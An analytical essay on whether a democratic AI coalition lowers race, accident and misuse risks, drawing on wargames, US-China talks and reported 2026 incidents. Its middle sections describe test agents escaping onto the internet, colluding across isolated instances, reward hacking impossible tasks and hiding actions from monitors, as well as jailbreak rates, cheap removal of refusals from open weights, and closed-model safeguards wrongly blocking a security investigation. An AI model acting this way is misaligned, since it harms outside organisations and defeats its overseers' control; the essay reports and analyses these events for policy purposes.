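The players form four teams. Two represent governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two represent technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses up to two political actions and decides what AI research to do, without knowing what the others have chosen. The teams can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then works out what happens. The teams aim to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine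 did. A team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

Several patterns kept coming up:

- The teams usually split into an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, with companies siding with their own governments.
- The bloc that was losing often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.
- More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so there was no single winner.
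- Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events.
- Disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the world less stable.
- Governments that tried to negotiate near the end usually failed to find a satisfactory deal. When they did sign something in a hurry, players often broke it.

Players got the best results when they recognised the danger early, built trust over years and agreed on ways to check that everyone kept to the rules. Even then, the ending usually depended on a dice roll. The facilitators came to believe that guaranteeing autonomy for both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to success. They even became more willing to accept China winning, provided an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

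Such a guarantee would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991". A coalition that wants to isolate its adversaries until they give up competing can't easily convince them that their political systems are safe. Aschenbrenner's offer of noninterference would fit such a guarantee better, but he wanted to make it only after the United States had won.

These games can't show how likely a race is, because the designers built one into the rules. The designers also made companies pull ahead unless governments acted early, so the governments' slowness was partly a product of the design. The facilitators, who later wrote the paper, had a lot of influence over each story. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for much of the rest.

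The choice of players is another problem. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI, and at least 39 games included people with some expertise in the field or in training for it. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. How these players acted in the role of Xi Jinping is weak evidence of what Xi would do.

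The games are more useful for finding gaps in a plan. Supporters of the coalition tend to describe what the leader would do with its advantage, but players repeatedly found that they also had to account for the loser's army.

### Negotiating while building a bloc

Events in the autumn of 2026 tested whether a coalition makes cooperation with China harder. Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel would let each government warn the other about a serious incident before it grew into a security crisis. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the channel was still not working by mid-November and that the two sides were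 relying on direct contact between senior officials.

Then, within a week, the United States annoyed Beijing by announcing the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November and the new rule on rented chips a day later. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings" and attempts to divide countries by ideology, but said it was still in contact with Washington about the leaders' next meeting.

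Trump and Xi met as planned in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had asked the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

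Forming a bloc did not stop the two governments from talking, or from reaching an agreement four days later. The agreement was fairly easy, because neither government is likely to want a machine to start a war without human approval. It does not limit how either country trains or releases its models, and neither side seems to have announced a way to check compliance or that the incident channel was working. Nobody can know whether Xi would have offered more if the declaration and the chip rule had not come first.

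There is even less sign that the coalition gave the United States leverage. In November 2024, a year before Pax Silica existed, Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Washington had used its control of chips to win concessions, it would presumably have offered China some chips in return. But Bessent said that Trump had held firm and that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence. China hardly buys the H200, so access to it gives Washington little to bargain with, though newer chips might be more tempting.

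The US position may be a bigger obstacle to binding rules than China's resentment of the coalition the United States is building. China says it wants global rules, but Trump told leaders at the same summit that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

Washington and Beijing still have reasons to keep relations calm. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that their trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027 and that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December. The coalition is also young, and its declaration requires very little of its members. Beijing may react differently if they start enforcing common controls that clearly hold China back.

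### Slowing down without falling behind

Amodei has tried to address both worries. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He wrote that he had become convinced of this over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. In 2024 he had wanted the coalition to scale quickly. He now accepted something close to Tegmark's premise that AI's capabilities were growing faster than people's ability to control them, but he still supported seeking the lead because failing to build AI could simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

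The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it was following its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where competition law or other rules got in the way. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's.

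Amodei insists that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he still wants tighter chip controls and stronger protection against theft and distillation. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei admits the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

Suppose the democracies have a four-month lead, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, and both sides are progressing at the same speed. If the democracies stop completely, China will catch up in four months. If they slow to half speed, China will catch up in eight months, but by then the democracies will have made four months' worth of progress. In both cases, the most capable AI arrives only four months later than it would have otherwise.

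Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. By this arithmetic, the democracies would need a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is the lead Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure. A shorter lead might be enough if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, since they would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. Otherwise, the plan works only if the lead becomes much longer than it is now or China slows down too.

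It is hard to pursue both a longer lead and a slowdown, because the controls that would lengthen the lead also make Beijing less likely to believe that the slowdown is about safety. The Chinese state-run Global Times attacked Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump also rejected the plan, arguing that the United States could not risk losing its advantage. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported it.

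The order of the steps may not help prevent a race either, because China would join last, after the democracies had written the standards. Rendall and colleagues suggest starting some of the cooperation much earlier, by inviting Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety and sharing methods for keeping AI under control. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In some game-theory models, small safety improvements can encourage a follower to take more risks. But just as the United States could share the locks without sharing the bomb, a coalition could often share a safety method without giving away its best models.

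## Have the leading developers in democracies avoided accidents?

Leading American developers have not avoided accidents. In 2026, their AI models broke into other organisations' computer systems, although nobody at the companies intended it. The damage seems to have been fairly small. But a coalition would rely on these companies to use its lead carefully, and they were already ahead of their Chinese competitors when the accidents happened. It is much harder to tell whether Chinese developers would have done worse.

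### The breaches of 2026

The largest known case began when OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Between 9 and 13 July, AI agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test.

OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the dangers of advanced AI, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

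Many of these agents were working on impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during a training run for the main model involved, and that the training had rewarded it.

OpenAI's agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the repairs took Hugging Face's security team two weeks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

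OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how serious this was. They repaired the affected system and the tests resumed. OpenAI had monitors for this kind of behaviour but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the version of the monitors it was using in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

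Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to a timeline that the software developer Simon Willison pieced together from an OpenAI conference talk (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

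That announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they broke into three organisations. In one case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

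Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September, it disclosed a fourth case, from January, and withdrew part of that explanation, which had relied too much on the models' statements that they were in a simulation. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better isolation would have prevented all four breaches, but Anthropic also had a model willing to do harm to finish a task.

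The evidence for the remaining cases is weaker. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026), a secondary account, lists Meta among the companies whose agents escaped a test, and no outside review of Meta's case seems to have appeared. The Google case comes from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of other reporting. Outside researchers ran that experiment, and Epoch AI, whose website was targeted, could not confirm that the agents were using Google's model.

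| Developer | Date | Scale and harm | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and took limited private data | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| Anthropic | From January | Four cases; the models stole login details, copied user data and deleted records | Anthropic on 30 July and in September |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Reported in August | Unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs | UK AI Security Institute |
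| Meta | July or August | Agents reached an outside organisation's systems | Meta |
| OpenAI | 20 September | An agent in training contacted an outside chatbot | OpenAI, by 25 September |
| Google, according to the researchers | 20 October | About 40 agents sought confidential data on Epoch AI's website | The researchers and Epoch AI; press reports on 16 November |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. One was probably the Australian government. According to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), it opened an investigation after an agent read non-public files and wrote new ones to an internal server. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least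 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of those cases public. As IBTimes UK points out, this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegation.

Some lapses happened without any hacking. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered conversations with Anthropic's contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report in which it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

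### What the companies did with their lead

Supporters of the coalition expect companies to use their lead to become safer, which even an accident-prone company can do. Anthropic has nearly written this expectation into its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

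This change supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a developer can risk stopping only when nobody is close behind. But under the new rule, Anthropic could continue development with inadequate safeguards if any competitor was close, including an American one. The company also changed the rule by itself and could do so again.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down in 2026, at least in part:

- In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which models practise) for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.
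- On 23 July, Anthropic stopped its hacking tests. It also paused its riskier training on unreleased models for several weeks.
- In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it planned to release. It was still holding back its largest planned training run on 26 August.
- On 25 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training and testing its most capable models, after the escape five days earlier. It resumed training on 1 October.

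OpenAI may have sacrificed more by deciding not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. By November, Inc. Russia was reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra might also be delayed, though OpenAI had not confirmed any connection with the breaches. Shelving a finished product is probably the best example so far of a leading developer giving up something valuable for safety.

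Anthropic also deserves some credit for the April freeze, which it began before anyone had discovered the breaches. But the reason for the freeze, as the company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), was that by the spring it was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. This happened even though it had a lead over China at the time.

The other pauses followed accidents and were short. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted less than three weeks in total, while even the low estimates put the American lead over China at about four months, so neither company needed a longer lead to pause for that long. They seem to have changed their behaviour because they discovered, partly in public, that their models had attacked someone.

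METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Anthropic completed three training runs for unreleased models between July and October, the same period in which it paused some of its riskier training and Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

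These facts don't quite contradict each other, because Amodei was asking for a coordinated slowdown and had not promised that Anthropic would slow down alone. Keeping a model unreleased also protects the public from some dangers, but it doesn't prevent accidents inside the company, and Anthropic can use the model to build the next one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

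### Which competitors the companies feared

Anthropic argues that close competition with China would push American companies to release models before testing them properly. The prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't explain much of what happened in 2026. If Chinese developers are several months behind, an American developer's nearest competitor is probably another American company.

The companies' public statements don't make clear whom they were worried about. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke in August of an urgent need to prepare for similar development "outside of OpenAI and in the broader world". That could mean Anthropic, Google, China or all of them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended withholding details of the company's acceleration, saying they were commercially sensitive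 and could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market, which gives it a reason to impress investors regardless of what China does.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, the Indian Express reported. If they meant it, several American companies would prefer to go more slowly but don't want to be the first to slow down. Pushing China further back wouldn't solve this problem. Anthropic distinguishes slowing down within one company from slowing down across the field, which it says needs coordination between government and industry.

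China probably influences American companies' caution more through US government policy than directly. Trump's rejection of the slowdown shows how fear of China can be used to argue against rules that might keep American companies from racing one another. A longer lead over China could weaken that argument, but it could also give a president who wants to win even less reason to interfere. In either case, the coalition's members would have to regulate their own developers, which they could do without a longer lead.

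### How Chinese developers compare

The best evidence that Chinese developers are less careful is that few of them publish safety test results. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic doesn't name the source of these figures in its text, and Chinese practice may have changed since. Anthropic also acknowledges that more researchers at Chinese developers are worried about safety than before.

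The Future of Life Institute's independent AI Safety Index from summer 2025 is broadly consistent with this. The Institute gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and failed both Chinese companies it assessed, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. It cautioned that the grades were partly based on how much companies share information and regulate themselves, which is less common in China because the state already regulates AI.

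Chinese law does require some testing before release. Since August 2023, companies have needed a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessments focus mainly on what a model says, particularly about politics, and weren't designed to find an agent that hacks its way out of a test. The rules also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they wouldn't have covered OpenAI's experiment in July.

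No Chinese developer seems to have disclosed a breach like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. This doesn't show that Chinese developers are safer, because a model has to be good at hacking before it can break into a company by accident. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking skills at four to seven months, so Chinese models comparable to those involved in July might arrive between November 2026 and February 2027. After that, an absence of Chinese incidents will be better evidence of safety, but only if somebody is looking for them.

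A company could easily miss an accident. Anthropic's earliest breach happened in January, but the company didn't begin searching for breaches until July. A developer that never searched would have no accidents on record. Developers of open-weight models may never hear about accidents that happen when their models run on other people's computers.

The incidents are also too few and too different to compare accident rates, even among American companies. In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 runs led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. In the British tests, agents took unauthorised actions in about one run in 12, but the testers had deliberately given the models internet access, and an unauthorised action is not necessarily a breach. The results depend heavily on how people set up a test and what they count.

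American companies clearly publish more about accidents than Chinese companies do, but it is still unknown whether they have fewer accidents with equally capable models.

### What the press, courts and auditors added

Supporters of the coalition could reasonably argue that openness is the real advantage of democracies. Accidents happen everywhere, but in a democracy journalists, courts and independent researchers can expose them and force companies to improve. The events of 2026 support part of this argument.

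Openness helped most with finding further cases. Hugging Face disclosed its case publicly, OpenAI then admitted responsibility, and two days later Anthropic began its own search. Anthropic found its fourth case while collecting records for METR, when it noticed a group of tests that its first search had missed. It then extended the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

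Outside researchers also found problems that had not yet caused an accident. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Journalists and politicians mostly made it harder for companies to control what the public learned. In September, Mills (2026) revealed in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only about a week of events. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, sent Anthropic two letters that could embarrass the company but not compel it to answer. In the second, Casar (2026) complained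 that Anthropic had withheld its logs and had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted limits over the previous year.

On 30 September, Bonta, California's attorney general, ordered OpenAI to provide information. According to Infobae, he received a 14-page letter about events that were already public, without the documents he wanted. He sued on 16 November, asking the court to fine OpenAI and make it change how it tests its models. The complaint says that the September escape continued for two hours after OpenAI detected it, because nothing stopped the run automatically. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety, and the case has only just begun.

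The companies still decide much of what outsiders can see. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove any non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions. In November, however, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers have to trust METR's judgement about material they cannot check.

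Nearly all of this scrutiny came after the harm. Governments in a coalition could make it earlier and more reliable with a few common rules:

- **Include internal training and testing.** Many of the models behind the breaches were unreleased, so the Paris Declaration's commitment on shutdown mechanisms is a better starting point than Amodei's pre-release tests.
- **Set a deadline for reporting incidents.** Companies would have to tell the victims and every affected government within a fixed time, which the Paris Declaration does not require.
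- **Give investigators independent access.** The Decoder describes METR's proposal for investigations into the root causes of serious incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests narrower ones first. A public authority, rather than the company, could decide what to keep secret.
- **Regulate outside testers.** The same partner built the tests behind all four Anthropic breaches. Anthropic now asks its partners to check that a test is properly isolated and that its tasks are possible, and a coalition could require this of everyone.

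The United States did not join the Paris Declaration, but these rules would do little good without it, because the developers involved in all of the known breaches are based there.

OpenAI objects that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that all large developers share, and it has a point about the incentives. A company that searches thoroughly for accidents and publishes them currently looks worse than one that does neither. A common duty to search and report would remove much of that disadvantage, so it might even benefit the companies.

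## Does keeping the strongest models inside the coalition reduce misuse?

Keeping the strongest models inside the coalition probably reduces misuse for a while, at least in hacking, where most of the evidence comes from. Coalition developers may build better safeguards than their rivals, so that their models refuse more harmful requests. Defenders can also use a dangerous ability to prepare while only a few developers have it, before attackers get it. Either benefit is possible without the other. For example, a coalition could have a long lead but safeguards that users can get past by lying convincingly.

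### How well the safeguards work

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, sent openly malicious requests to DeepSeek and American models using a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, responded to 94% of the requests, while the American models responded to 8%. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists the American models as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. Agents built on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

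NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, didn't give the number of requests in its announcement. The announcement wasn't neutral either, since the Commerce Secretary used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that the testers ran DeepSeek's published weights themselves instead of using the company's service, so the test didn't include any filters on that service. Still, the result fits an earlier one from January 2025, when researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on the original R1 and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025).

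One of the American models, gpt-oss, is open-weight like DeepSeek's. The difference between 94% and 8% therefore probably has more to do with how the companies trained their models than with whether they published the weights.

In April 2026, researchers from nine institutions and programmes evaluated Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *Kimi K2.5*, a machine-written summary of their work, the model was about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused fewer requests about dangerous materials and cooperated more with misuse. The summary gives no sample sizes. Some of the researchers came from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.

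Chinese safeguards have improved since then, but unevenly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) tested another Chinese open-weight model on 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose, first asked plainly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of 10 tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose.

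GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The biology test measured only whether a model answered and in how much detail, so a confident wrong answer would also have counted against it. The comparison favoured the American models somewhat, because they had their companies' extra filters switched on while GLM-5.2 ran on CAISI's own servers. This setup fairly tests what someone gets by downloading the model, but it is less informative about Z.ai's own service.

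Later models did no better on disguised or purely technical requests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in a joint July test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. GLM-5.3, which followed in August, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the security company Irregular gave it, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

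### Why published weights are hard to protect

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer filter every request, ban abusive users or withdraw the model. Before release, it can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but that training works by changing the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them again to undo it.

One tester in the Kimi K2.5 evaluation spent less than $500 on compute and about ten hours to reduce the model's refusals from 100% to 5% while keeping its core abilities. CAISI therefore treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. A determined attacker could probably remove gpt-oss's refusals in much the same way, so DeepSeek's 94% result matters most for people who use a model without modifying it.

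Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Companies in countries likely to join the coalition also publish model weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss, Meta released the Llama models, and Mistral AI, in France, has released many open-weight models. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives a good example of why. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried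 to investigate using closed models such as Claude Opus, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

A coalition could forbid its own companies to publish dangerous models, but this would do little to stop Chinese companies from publishing theirs. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, and a ban on Western alternatives would probably send more users to Chinese models. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report, proposes letting developers publish more capable models as they show that doing so is safe, as a compromise. If the coalition adopted this rule, it would at least keep members from giving away the abilities they were trying to keep from others, though it would work much better if Chinese developers followed it too.

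### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best real-world test of limiting a dangerous ability to a few users began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The company chose a staged release, in which selected users get a model first and others get it later or never. About 50 organisations could use the model through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in important software. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them.

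Other models could already find software flaws. Mythos Preview worried Anthropic's researchers because it could also turn flaws into attack tools and combine those tools into a complete attack, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that 99% of the serious flaws the model had found were still unpatched at its launch. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

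Defenders gained a lot in the first few weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox two releases earlier with an older Claude model. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Most of these figures come from Anthropic and make its product look good.

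The results for open-source software are more useful because outsiders checked some of them. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws in more than 1,000 projects as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security companies, had examined 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75, or about one in seven. Some of the other reports were only a few weeks old, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. But several maintainers already had too much work, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly. A head start is less useful if maintainers can't fix flaws as fast as they receive reports.

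In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools eventually. Many of them will benefit without access, because a fix to Firefox, for example, reaches everyone who updates it, but such fixes won't help a small company with its own badly written payroll system.

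### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had already come close within weeks of that model's appearance. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the institute's full simulated attacks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards.

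Open-weight models followed in the summer. The next table shows scores on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. A model scores higher the closer it gets to taking full control of the program.

| Model | Release | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026, selected users only | 57% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026, public but closed | 41% | CAISI |
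| GLM-5.2 | June 2026, open-weight | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, open-weight | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026, open-weight | 54% | Z.ai |

The last score needs the most caution because it comes from GLM-5.3's own developer, Z.ai, and the journalists Baptista and Chen noted that nobody had independently verified it. Z.ai also reported 78% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's newer restricted model, so GLM-5.3 was still well behind the frontier.

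But Anthropic, which has no reason to flatter Z.ai, got similar results in its own test. GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, the Straits Times reported. The difference is larger on long, multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). It then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. So hacking ability close to what Anthropic had restricted in April was free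 to download less than five months later.

The head start was even shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting certain flaws in June. This is partly good news, because defenders also need to find flaws.

The next Chinese models may spread more slowly. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. If the ban takes effect, it will help the coalition limit the spread of dangerous capabilities.

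That would hurt defenders elsewhere. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai took down a public list of flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and said it would publish future findings through Chinese state databases. This would give Beijing more control over what other countries learned and when.

### What a lead buys a defender

Suppose a hospital group needs six months to find, test and install fixes for the flaws that a new model can exploit. With a four-month lead, close to the lower estimates of the current gap, attackers get a comparable model two months before the hospitals finish. An 18-month lead, the middle of the range that Anthropic hopes to secure, would let the hospitals finish a year before attackers get one.

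This assumes that the hospitals start on the first day. Anthropic's second group of partners had to wait about two months.

| Lead | Hospitals start at once | Hospitals start two months late |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Exposed for 2 months | Exposed for 4 months |
| 18 months | Finished 12 months early | Finished 10 months early |

The six-month figure is invented but plausible. Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days while the software's maintainers work on a fix, then for around 45 days after the fix so users can install it. If the fix takes the full 90 days, getting it to everyone could take about four and a half months in total, which is longer than a four-month lead.

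Models also keep improving. Suppose a new one appears every four months and reveals a new set of flaws. If attackers are four months behind and the hospitals take six months to fix each set, the hospitals will be vulnerable about half the time. With an 18-month lead, they would always finish before attackers caught up, provided that they could work on more than one set at once. The case for a longer lead is strong here because the benefit comes all at once, when the lead becomes longer than repairs take.

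Speeding up repairs has the same effect. If the hospitals could finish in three months instead of six, a four-month lead would be enough. Paying more open-source maintainers might achieve this sooner than tightening export controls would, and the coalition could do both.

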